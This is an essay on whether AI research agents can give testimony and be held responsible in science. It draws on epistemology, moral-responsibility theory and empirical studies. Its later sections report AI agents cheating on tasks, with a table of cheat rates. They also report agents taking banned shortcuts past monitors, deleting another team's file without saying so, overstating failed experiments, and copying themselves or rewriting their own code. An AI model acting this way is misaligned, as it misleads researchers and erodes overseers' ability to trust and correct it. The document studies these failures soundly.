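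On this view, the agent's sentence could give the team knowledge if the process behind it reliably produces true reports. The missing log doesn't make the sentence less reliable, but it makes its reliability much harder for the team to check. The team might even know that the solvent was harmless without being able to show a referee why. That would be acceptable in everyday life, where people know many things they couldn't defend, but a scientific paper has to give reasons that others can examine.

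The assurance view fits AI least well. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* develops Angus Ross's suggestion that a speaker offers listeners a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. If the colleague blushes when someone mentions the control, the blush is evidence that something went wrong, whether or not she wants to reveal it. When she says that the control showed no effect, she freely takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and that makes her words a reason to believe it. Edward Hinchman holds the related view that telling someone something is an invitation to trust.

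On the assurance view, the colleague has given the team her word, and the plate reader has supplied evidence. The agent's sentence is worded exactly like the colleague's, but if language models cannot assert or promise anything, as van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker argue about ChatGPT, then nobody has guaranteed that it is true. The team can still treat the sentence as evidence, like the plate reader's figures, but it can't take the agent's word. Whether an AI system could ever give its word depends on what it takes to be a responsible agent.

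### What does a guarantee add?

Frederick Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, doubts that a speaker's guarantee is a reason to think a claim true. Moran compares telling with promising, but Schmitt finds the comparison weak. If someone promises Elmer and Alma to weed the garden, and Elmer accepts while Alma shrugs, only Elmer is entitled to count on it. If the same person assures them that it rained in Portland, that person has vouched for the rain whether or not they accept this. A promise also binds a person who made it carelessly, whereas a careless assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe what was said.

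Moran allows for the last point. On his account, an assurance only makes the speaker's words something that can be a good or bad reason for belief. Whether the reason is good depends on whether the speaker was sincere and had done the work the claim required. Schmitt replies that the assurance may give the listener a practical reason to go along with the speaker, but it still does nothing to justify the belief. He adds that the theory handles small children badly, since they must learn from testimony before they have much else to go on.

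Schmitt seems right that a guarantee doesn't by itself make it any more likely that the solvent was harmless. But a colleague who would be embarrassed by a false report has a motive to recheck the data before she speaks, so her guarantee is also ordinary evidence, which even a reductionist can count in her favour. The guarantee also tells the team whom to go to if the control turns out to be contaminated. Training might make an AI system just as careful, but the team would need separate evidence of that, and would still need someone else to go to about a contaminated control.

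### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen argues that AI undermines the best available account of how scientists come to know things together. She calls it the "necessary trust view" and finds it in the work of Hardwig and many later philosophers. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists depend on one another's work, often without the expertise to check it.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if scientists can trust each other in the moral sense, and if training, peer review and good records give them rational grounds for doing so.
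3. Only agents who can take responsibility for what they do are suitable objects of such trust.
4. Scientists may depend on an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
5. Nobody can fully understand how many of the AI systems now used in science reach their results.
6. So scientists depend on systems that they can't trust, and no trustworthy person can take informed responsibility for those systems.

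She concludes that the necessary trust view can't account for AI-based science, and that no other account does better.

The second premise requires moral trust because reliability is only part of what scientists need from each other. Someone who classifies tumours has to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cancers, and colleagues who use the results must trust that the choice was reasonable. The fourth premise follows the common view that people who cross a bridge trust its engineers, not the bridge.

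The fifth premise comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque to a person if, given the kind of creature she is, she could never know everything relevant about it. Many other things are opaque to her only because she hasn't learned about them. Koskinen illustrates how essential opacity can hide mistakes with a 2018 experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, garish, round patch that can be printed and placed in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it, and it wasn't entirely clear why. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake.

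Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if it has proved consistently reliable. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out trust and responsibility. Another proposal Koskinen considers treats the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for both. Some versions require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong, which may not be possible with an opaque system. Andy Clark's version drops that requirement, but then much of the agent's reasoning is inaccessible to the scientist and her colleagues. If only the human counts as an agent, the AI system is what Koskinen calls a quasi-agent. Scientists depend on it much as they depend on a colleague, but it can't be responsible for anything.

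Her argument concerns only cases where an opaque system's output is part of the justification. She has no objection to scientists who get a hypothesis from such a system and then test it by other means.

### Is opacity the problem?

In one of his two replies to Koskinen, *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Uwe Peters (2024) points out that some AI systems, such as decision trees, are completely transparent and often as accurate as opaque ones. That helps with classifying tidy data, but research agents that can write a whole paper run on large language models, which nobody fully understands.

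He also argues that Koskinen asks too much in holding that a person can take full responsibility for a system only if they understand everything relevant about how it works. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He compares this to the position of parents, who are usually liable for damage their three-year-old does although they have no idea what goes on in the child's brain. He worries that Koskinen's standard would let developers deny responsibility for their products on the grounds that the products are opaque.

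In her 2024 response, which Peters quotes in his second reply, Koskinen accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for selling tools they can't vouch for. She denies that this responsibility amounts to vouching for what the tools produce. The example of the child supports her more than it supports Peters, because parents who pay for a broken window make amends without confirming the child's story about who broke it.

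Peters objects, more persuasively, that human minds are opaque too. Scientists don't know everything that influences their judgments, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. Koskinen anticipates this and answers that a scientific claim needs a public justification, which doesn't have to resemble the thought process behind the claim.

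In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters compares AI systems with a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques, mention her training on thousands of scans and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Similarly, software that explains an opaque classifier can highlight the parts of an image that mattered most, and developers can test the explanation by masking those parts and checking whether the classifier performs worse. Peters admits that these tools may still need a lot of improvement. He suggests that trust comes in degrees, so scientists might reasonably trust AI-based research somewhat less than research done by people alone.

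The cell experiment suggests that both of them put too much weight on opacity. If the agent had saved its commands and the plate readings, anyone could compare the treated and untreated cells again without knowing what happened inside the language model, just as they could check a colleague's work without knowing what happened inside the colleague's brain. A formal proof is the extreme case, since a program can check every step no matter who or what found the proof. Koskinen's worry is strongest when the AI system's output is itself the evidence, as when a classifier labels a million images that no person will look at.

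Her account of trust among humans explains what is wrong with the unlogged run. She notes that scientists are supposed to document their work so that other experts can check it if necessary. A colleague who kept no notebook would also have failed in that duty, but the team could ask what she remembered, and her reputation would suffer if she had made the result up. Once the agent's session is over, the team may have nothing left to question. Hardwig's chain of testimony is supposed to end with someone who has the evidence, but here it ends with only the agent's statement of the result.

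### AI as a tested instrument

Many scientists would say they should test an AI system like any other piece of equipment, rather than take its word as they would a colleague's. They could point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends a similar view. Among other philosophers, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan holds that opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. According to Durán and Formanek, evidence for such trust might come from checks of the software, tests of whether results survive small changes, expert knowledge, and the method's history of successes and failures.

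Indrė Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, explains why testing a system that learns is harder than testing a thermometer. A conventional instrument converts a signal into a quantity by a fixed rule, usually based on the physics of the measurement, so calibrating it against known standards shows how large its errors tend to be. A system that learns gets its rule from training data, and two systems with different training can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. Its users often don't know what the training data contained or where the system fails. For example, computer scientists often build and validate the systems that doctors later use to read medical images. Passing the original tests is therefore weaker evidence that a system will work in a new hospital.

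Research agents are even harder to calibrate. A plate reader makes the same kind of measurement thousands of times, so its error rate is a good guide to the next reading. An agent may do something different in every study, so "the control experiment showed no effect" may summarise different steps each time.

The agent can also fail in a way that is unusual for an instrument. A plate reader may give the wrong figure for a sample, but it won't normally produce plausible figures for a plate that nobody put in. A language model can write that a control showed no effect even if nobody ran one, which would be fraud in a colleague. Anyone who treats the agent as an instrument therefore has to check that the experiment took place, as well as test how accurately the agent describes results, and the first check is very hard without a log.

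### AI as a new kind of testifier

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller put AI systems somewhere between instruments and people. They think users can have "quasi-trust" in a device, meaning expectations about how it ought to behave, though they agree this falls short of moral trust. They call its assertion-like outputs "quasi-testimony". Freiman later defined "AI-testimony" as an output that no human was directly involved in producing, that expresses a proposition or lets people infer one, and that seems to its audience much like human testimony. The agent's sentence seems to qualify, but the plate reader's figures don't, because they don't come across as something a person is saying.

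In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Ian Bell objects that a new label doesn't help anyone decide when to believe the output. Bell recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is a model. Conclusions about people carry over to AI systems only when they depend on features that people and AI systems share. For example, someone choosing between two experts would look at their track records, signs of bias and whether other experts agree with them, all of which have counterparts in AI systems.

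Bell's main illustration goes back to Hardwig's view that laypeople may defer to an expert even if they haven't done the expert's reasoning, couldn't do it and can't assess it. The philosopher Amber Ross adapted these conditions to opaque AI. In Ross's version, people should defer to an opaque system only if neither humans nor transparent systems have done the task at the same scale, transparent systems can't practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available.

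Bell also lists features of human testifiers that have no counterpart in AI systems. They include holding beliefs, being sincere, being vulnerable to the consequences of a mistake and being a fitting target of resentment. Bell thinks most questions about how AI systems function as sources of knowledge don't depend on these differences. That is plausible when the question is which of two systems is more accurate. But whether an AI system can take responsibility for a result does depend on them, so by Bell's own rules the model can't answer that question.

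The model is more useful for deciding what to do about the control experiment. Bell lets us change the imagined testifier to fit the system, and suggests modelling an AI medical adviser with a flat manner as a doctor who lacks normal emotional responses. The unlogged agent is then like a fast, well-read colleague who says she ran the control last night but kept no notes, no longer remembers it, and has no career that a false report could harm. A sensible team would not publish on her word, but would run the control again and keep full records.

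Running the control again may also be easier than checking was for Hardwig's physicists, who had to take each other's word because checking would have taken more time and money than anyone had. If the control were a computer simulation, an agent might repeat it in minutes, and the team would have less need to take anyone's word for the result. They would still have some need to, since a second run of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake, and a control with living cells takes days.

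In practice, the operator usually reads the agent's summary and tells the team that the control showed no effect. She has then given her own word, and the others may hold her to it. But by Moran's standard her assurance is poor, because she hasn't done the work that would entitle her to give it. Without a log, she can honestly guarantee only that the agent's summary describes a clean control. If she had the log and the raw readings, she could check the control herself, and the team could then take her word for the result as it would any colleague's.

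## Could an AI system meet the conditions for being held responsible?

An AI research agent can give its word that a control experiment was clean only if others can rightly hold it to its word. Philosophers broadly agree that to be held responsible, a person must understand the norms that apply, know what they are doing, have control over it, and be able to change course when given a good reason. People are ordinarily excused when they fail one of these conditions. For example, colleagues would not blame a sleepwalker for knocking over a rack of samples, or a technician for using a bottle that somebody else had mislabelled.

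Philosophers disagree about how much a responsible person must know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates two disputes: whether people deserve blame only if they realised they were doing wrong, and whether they are responsible only for consequences they foresaw. Blaming people only when they realised they were doing wrong would excuse nearly every honest error in science. The Potsdam authors did not know that Uzbekistan's figures were wrong, but critics could still fault them for not checking. Responsibility for a scientific claim depends more on what an author could have found out than on what the author knew.

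The philosopher Christian List takes this into account. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible:

- *Moral agency.* The agent can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- *Knowledge.* It has the information it needs to judge its choices in this way, or reasonable access to that information.
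- *Control.* It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List assumes that any agent that meets all three conditions, perhaps slightly refined, is fit to be held responsible. The conditions do not require feelings or a body, and much of the dispute about AI systems is over whether they should.

### Blame for a bad belief

It might be easier to blame an AI system for a belief than for an action. Epistemic blame is criticism of someone for thinking badly, whether or not it harmed anyone. Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, uses the example of Maud, who is clairvoyant but has no evidence that she is and plenty of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. She clairvoyantly comes to believe that the President is in New York, and keeps believing it when apparently live television pictures show the President in Washington. Her friends might rebuke her and even get angry,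 but Brown doubts that they would punish her, resent her, or expect an apology or compensation. On Brown's account, they blame her because they believe that she broke a norm of belief without excuse and wish that she hadn't, and this disposes them to reproach her or demand her reasons.

The survey article *Epistemic Blame* describes a less emotional alternative proposed by Cameron Boult. Members of an epistemic community expect one another to meet certain standards of thinking, and they intend to trust one another's word unless they have good reason not to. To blame someone epistemically is to judge that they have fallen short of these standards and therefore to trust them less. If a colleague turns out to be dogmatic about climate change, others may stop taking their word on it.

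Boult treats epistemic blame as a change in one's relationship with someone, such as trusting them less. Researchers already trust a model less after they catch it inventing references, so on this account an AI system seems easy to blame. But they also stop trusting a plate reader that drifts, so the account would seem to let them blame instruments too. In *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, Adam Piovarchy objects that Boult's account removes the difference between people who deserve blame and people who have an excuse. For example, colleagues would sensibly rely less on someone whose memory was failing, without holding it against them. Boult could answer that the relationship is mutual, so only a party with expectations about other people's thinking can belong to it. A plate reader has no such expectations, but a research agent that questions other people's data and decides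 whose results to use comes closer to having them.

Brown has a better test for telling blame from a mere loss of confidence. Two people fall for the same fallacy, one with the intelligence and training to see through it and the other with neither. It would be fair to rebuke only the first; the second needs an explanation and some practice. AI systems could qualify for blame under this test. If a model reliably finds currency errors when asked to look for them but then approves a dataset that contains one, it failed to use an ability it had.

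But epistemic blame covers only part of epistemic responsibility. Maud owes nobody a correction, and Brown points out that she has no professional duty to get the President's whereabouts right. Scientists who publish papers do have such duties. They are more like the developer in another of Brown's examples, who believes against the evidence that the cladding on a tower block is safe. The developer is morally as well as epistemically to blame, because other people's lives depend on the belief. An AI system open to epistemic blame could be criticized for not knowing better, but it might still owe nobody a correction.

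*The Testimony Gap* (2025) denies AI systems even the first part. It argues that whatever prevents machines from being responsible for their actions also prevents anyone from holding them to account for the epistemic value of their outputs. It concludes that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is too strong if Lackey is right that people can learn from any sufficiently reliable source, but the claim about accountability doesn't depend on that conclusion.

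### Understanding and motivation

Resnik and colleagues argue that today's research agents should not be authors because they are not moral agents. Like Peters, they use the example of a three-year-old, who can break a plate in a gift shop without being morally responsible for it.

Resnik and colleagues argue that a moral choice requires a judgment based on understanding one's obligations and an internal motivation to act on that judgment. An AI system may behave in line with moral principles without understanding them or being moved by them. They think there is too little evidence that current systems have the properties that understanding and motivation depend on. They list a body, consciousness, self-awareness, metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), a personal history, and moral emotions such as shame and guilt. They acknowledge that some philosophers use less demanding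 criteria and attribute a degree of moral agency to existing systems.

These properties are not equally important for science. A body seems unnecessary for understanding that a currency conversion is wrong. Shame matters more, because it can make people recheck work that nobody else will check, though another motive might have the same effect. Consciousness is the most difficult property. If responsibility requires it, good conduct alone could not show that an AI system is responsible, and we would need a much better science of consciousness to settle the question.

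Resnik and colleagues cite incidents in which AI agents deleted files, shared confidential information, rewrote their own code and copied themselves without permission. These incidents are good reasons to supervise agents closely, but they don't prove that agents are unfit for blame, since we usually blame people who understand a rule and break it. Evidence that an agent never understood the rule would matter more, for instance if its conduct changed when someone reworded the rule. ChatGPT did something similar in 2023, when it refused co-authorship in conversation and accepted it in a table.

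### Nothing to lose

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, look for ways blame might harm an AI system. Blame would have to cause bad experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or lower the system's quality of life. Present systems probably have no painful experiences, and it is unclear what their interests or quality of life would be. Altehenger and Menges are willing to say that AI systems have desires, but they see no reason to think that blame generally frustrates them, as it does in people.

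Sanctions can benefit science even if the wrongdoer does not suffer. A retraction warns readers whether or not the author minds, and a journal can protect itself by checking a careless contributor's next paper more strictly. Deterring an AI system is harder. An AI research agent's earlier papers could lose citations after a retraction, as a scientist's do, but that risk would deter the agent only if it wanted citations, foresaw the loss and took more care because of it.

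A developer could try to give an AI system a stake in its reputation, for example by training it to seek computing time and laboratory access and then making both depend on its record. The system would then have something to lose, at least in the sense that blame could frustrate its desires. But it would also have a motive to hide its mistakes, as scientists do, and it might lack the scruples that stop many of them. Journals might reasonably prefer an AI system with no such stake.

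### Which thing would be responsible?

Anyone who wants to hold an AI system responsible has to say what they mean by the system. It could be the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. But the same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and a model that misreports an experiment in one may have behaved well in all the others. The system could also be a single session, but sessions usually end long before anyone finds the error. A research agent with its own memory can last longer, but its operator can still replace the model, edit the memory or start a second copy.

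Resnik and colleagues leave open when an updated agent is still the same one. Copying is a harder problem than updating, because human institutions have long dealt with people who change but never with people who are copied. Suppose a research agent with a good record runs as ten copies, and one of them fabricates data. Readers should trust the other nine less, since all ten have the same weights and tendencies. Yet it would be odd to blame the nine, because they fabricated nothing. In people, evidence of unreliability and grounds for blame usually apply to the same individual, but here the evidence applies to all ten copies and any blame only to the one that fabricated data.

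The answer may be partly a matter of convention. A university can remain the same institution after all its staff have left, because its charter, debts and archives carry over.

### The argument from companies

List's case for responsible AI starts from organisations such as firms and states. Economists and political scientists explain what these organisations do by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals of their own. List argues that if the best explanations require this assumption, it is reasonable to accept, at least provisionally, that the organisations really are agents.

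Companies can do harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. In 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible.

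List argues that a company is responsible only if it meets the three conditions, for example by having a compliance department or an ethics committee that judges what it may do, and by acting on those judgments. It isn't enough that somebody ought to be responsible, since a hurricane can cause enormous damage for which hardly any human is responsible without being responsible itself. Pettit calls an organisation that meets the conditions "conversable", meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. List sees nothing in the conditions that only a human being could satisfy, and suggests thinking of companies as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

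But a company can respond to reasons because the people in it can, and an AI system has no members to give it that ability. List replies that it only matters whether the whole organisation responds to reasons, however it does so, and accepts that an AI system would need some other mechanism. This is a good reply about giving reasons, but a weaker one about sanctions. A fine changes how a company behaves because it hurts the company's owners or employees, who then press for change. If a court took money from an AI system's own account, nobody would be hurt unless the developer or operator had a stake in that money.

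In 2021 List thought existing AI systems did not yet meet the conditions, above all moral agency. Research agents can now discuss whether it is acceptable to drop an outlier, defend their answer and revise an analysis after criticism. This makes them conversable, at least in a limited sense, but it doesn't show that they act on their own judgments of right and wrong.

Whether an agent meets the knowledge condition depends heavily on its operator. An agent has reasonable access to the facts about its own work if it has the raw data, the code and a log of its actions, but not if the operator has wiped its memory. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose fitting robots with an "ethical black box" that records their sensor readings and internal states, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Such a record would have helped both the agent and the team in the unlogged cell experiment.

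List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, spells out the control condition. An agent has free will if it has beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and acts as it does because of those beliefs and goals. It can meet this condition even if its algorithm is deterministic, just as judges can distinguish a premeditated crime from something a person did while sleepwalking without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature. List thinks that if a system's behaviour is best explained by saying that it chooses, that is good evidence that it does. A research agent that abandons a failing method and tries another plausibly meets the condition. An agent that reports whatever its user seems to hope for is a harder case, because either the user's hopes control the report or the agent controls it and is trying to please the user.

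List describes two ways to engineer moral agency. Developers can program explicit rules, which makes it easier to verify in advance that a system will comply. They can also train the system on many examples of good decisions, which may come closer to human judgment but is harder to verify. List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take full responsibility.

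In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's proposal, Da Silva objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because the technical challenges are great and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Science supports this objection, since referees can check a proof or a dataset without knowing whether a moral agent produced it.

### Is retraining a response to criticism?

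Some philosophers justify blame by the improvement it brings. Altehenger and Menges reject the idea that harm to the guilty is good in itself, but think it can still make sense to blame AI systems because blame has other uses, such as changing how its target behaves. They hold that this could be true even if AI systems are not blameworthy, and vice versa.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas has a more detailed theory of this kind, in which people at first behave well partly to avoid blame and gradually come to respond to the moral reasons behind it. *Epistemic Blame* describes how Piovarchy applies this to thinking: people's dislike of criticism gradually makes them responsive to evidence. Vargas's claim is about the practice of blame as a whole, and he still allows that a particular act of blame is justified because the person deserved it.

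Developers already change their models after complaints. If users report that a model invents references, the developer can train the next version to do it less. Brown gives a reason to doubt that this counts as the model responding to criticism. Drugs or brain surgery might also make a person behave better, but giving someone these treatments is not blaming them. Retraining changes the model's weights directly, without the model having to consider the complaint or agree with it. It also often produces a new model, so the one that behaves better is not quite the one that made the mistake.

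The comparison with surgery is a little unfair, because children don't begin by weighing reasons either, and Vargas's theory allows for that. But a good upbringing leaves a person able to judge criticism, including unfamiliar kinds, and to reject it when it is wrong. Researchers could test a retrained model for this ability by sending it a mix of sound objections and confident nonsense. If it gives in to all of them, it has only learned to avoid disapproval. It is responding to reasons, however it came to do so, if it accepts the sound objections, explains what is wrong with the others, and then looks for similar errors in work nobody has complained about.

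Correction during a session, or through an agent's memory, is a better candidate than retraining. Suppose a critic tells a research agent that its result depends on one country. The agent reruns the analysis without that country, traces the problem to a false crash in the data and withdraws its estimate. The agent changes its conclusion because of what the critic said, as the Potsdam authors did, and the system that improves is the one that made the mistake.

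### One error in three settings

Suppose an AI system approves a dataset containing a currency error like the Uzbek one, and a critic finds the error 16 months later.

A chatbot that approved the data in a single session may have met several of the conditions at the time, since it could tell good data from bad and could have explained its verdict. But by the time the critic writes, the session is over, and unless someone kept a transcript, a new session with the same model can only guess why the earlier one missed the error. A fluent guess would be worse than no answer if the critic mistook it for a memory. The only one left to question is the researcher who relied on the chatbot.

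A long-running research agent, with a memory and a public record of its studies, could do much better. It could look up what it had checked, explain why it was satisfied, publish a correction and search its other papers for the same mistake, perhaps more quickly than the Potsdam group could. Other researchers could trust it less on economic data while still relying on it for other things, which is roughly what Boult means by epistemic blame. If Shoemaker is right that answerability and accountability are separable, such an agent might one day be answerable without being accountable. A loss of trust would matter to it only if its goals depended on that trust, and its operator could delete its memory and launch a copy under another name. On Smith's view the agent would already be open to blame, though the blame would be easy to evade.

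If a company runs the system and answers for it, the company can be held to all five duties, because it has staff, money and a reputation that outlast any model. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the faulty mathematical manuscripts that its model had written. But a company's taking responsibility for an AI system's work doesn't make the system responsible.

*Epistemic Complicity* (Boult, 2024) starts from the distinction between direct responsibility for a wrong and indirect or vicarious responsibility for someone else's wrong. A company can be vicariously responsible for its AI system only if the system is itself capable of wrongdoing. Otherwise the company is directly responsible for releasing a bad dataset, as a manufacturer is for a faulty plate reader. List's view of organisations suggests that if a company put AI systems in charge of judging criticisms and deciding on corrections, those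 systems would be part of what makes the company conversable, even if they were not responsible agents themselves.

### What better models could not supply

More capable models could come closer to meeting several of the conditions. Developers can improve a model's understanding of research norms, its ability to weigh criticism, and its consistency when nobody is watching. Even impeccable conduct might not settle the argument about consciousness and internal motivation, because Resnik and colleagues require more than conduct.

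However capable a model became, holding it responsible would still require people to recognise it as the same contributor from year to year, preserve its record and apply penalties that its operator couldn't escape by restarting it. Journals could adopt some rules of this kind themselves, such as refusing work from an agent whose operator had deleted its history, or requiring every copy of an agent to carry the original's record up to when it was copied.

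An AI system could owe compensation only if the law made it liable. In 2017 a European Parliament report, which List discusses, recommended exploring a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they caused. List adds that they may need assets, financial guarantees or insurance to meet this responsibility. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) reports that US states are writing laws to prohibit personhood for machines, and describes the worry that it would draw responsibility away from humans. For example, a developer could give a research agent legal personality and a small bank account, and refer every complaint to the agent. To prevent this, the law would have to make the developer or operator pay whatever the agent could not.

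## Do AI systems find and admit their own errors?

Researchers can test whether an AI system corrects errors without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. In the Potsdam case, correction took four steps. Hsiang's group detected the error in the Uzbek data, and the authors admitted it. The authors and *Nature* then fixed the record with repaired data and a retraction, and the central banks' network warned the people who used its scenarios. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence about how well AI systems detect errors, admit them and heed warnings, but much less about whether they can fix the record.

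### Noticing that something is wrong

An AI system can correct a mistake more easily when something quickly reveals it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics with the search for new materials. Within seconds, a formal proof checker accepts a proof or reports in detail what failed. Computing whether a new material is stable takes hours and gives only a rough indication, and trying to make the material can take months and yield a result that somebody still has to interpret.

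In experiments from 2025, Ding and Li gave language models simulated discovery tasks. The models could extend known results in small steps, but they consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) found that research agents revised their beliefs in only limited cases, and that adding tools, memory or critic agents made little difference. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success, while everything built around the model accounted for 1.5%.

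Bisht and colleagues blame the training data. Published papers rarely describe how researchers noticed a problem and abandoned an idea, so a model trained on them learns from the conclusions but not the false starts. They conclude that scale alone won't solve the problem. But if the underlying model matters so much more than the system around it, a better model could still help a lot.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* gives examples of these failures. The researchers built six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to run the experiments and write the papers, and gave the system four machine learning research ideas. Three of the four attempts failed. In one project, the system went ahead with testing its hypothesis even though the baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below established benchmarks. An experienced researcher would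 have stopped to find out what was wrong with the baseline. In another, training runs timed out, and the system switched to a much simpler method instead of looking for the cause.

The fourth project did better, because the system changed course when its experiments failed. It tried to detect attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules by measuring how much the chatbot's answers varied. When this failed, the system investigated and found that well-trained chatbots refuse in such uniform terms that the method mistakes the trick for a harmless question. This is a small but real example of self-correction. The report covers only four projects with 2025 models and relies on observation to identify failures, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often.

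Some models also abandon correct answers. Training that relies too heavily on users' preferences can make a model overly agreeable, according to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), and an agreeable model may drop a sound result because a critic seems confident. Answers can also change when nobody objects. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools the same questions twice. The answers changed enough to alter the researchers' score in under 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and in 25% for Consensus, a tool for searching the scientific literature. It would be hard to say what an author had claimed if the author's answer depended on when you asked.

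### Errors in other people's papers

Finding errors in other people's papers takes much the same skill as finding one's own, but without the temptation to overlook them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) took up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals and gave their full text to three models that anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Thelwall asked the models whether each article contained any clear errors in its research methods, and told them to leave out errors they were unsure about.

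Gemma reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of each journal's articles, GPT-OSS in 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek in 58% to 86%. The share depended much more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall then checked reports from 30 articles by hand. Some of the reported errors did not exist, and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for Thelwall to be sure about.

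With so many false alarms, an editor would learn almost nothing from a warning. Suppose five papers in every hundred contain a serious error, and a checker flags all five but also flags 90% of the sound papers. The editor would have to examine about 90 papers to find the five bad ones, which is hardly better than reading all hundred. Editors would soon stop sending papers to a human referee who claimed to find clear errors in nine out of ten.

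Much stronger models now exist and may well raise fewer false alarms. Thelwall's models also had only the text. Hsiang's group found the Uzbek error by rerunning the analysis on the data, which careful reading could not replace. A research agent with access to the data could do the same. Anyone could check such a result in an afternoon, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms would be tolerable.

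### Cheating and overstated results

An agent that fakes a result is better placed than anyone else to know about the error. When an AI system passes an automated check without doing the task properly, researchers call it reward hacking or cheating. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates in this table come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

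| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With so few runs, the figures are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top of the table could easily change. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

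The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Models from the same company also differ, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Readers therefore learn little about how far to trust the work from a disclosure statement that mentions only that the authors "used AI".

Gray Swan's figures show how often the agents cheated, but not how often they admitted it. Faisal gives an example in which someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In a laboratory, failing to report the deletion would probably do more harm than the deletion itself, because the other team would keep working without knowing that anything was missing.

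Research agents also overstate results without any obvious trick. In the four projects that *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes, agents reported success when the experiment had plainly failed. They described a measured error of exactly zero as successful validation of the hypothesis, although it almost always means the code is broken. Drafts called the work the "first ever comprehensive assessment" of its subject even when the results were statistically invalid. Humans had to tone down the claims in the one paper that succeeded. The report's likely explanation is that training rewards models for being agreeable and helpful rather than sceptical.

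### Asking a model what it did

The obvious remedy is to ask the agent whether it cut corners. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried this in 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules of the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models that AISI tested took banned shortcuts. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the models may have cheated more often than it recorded.

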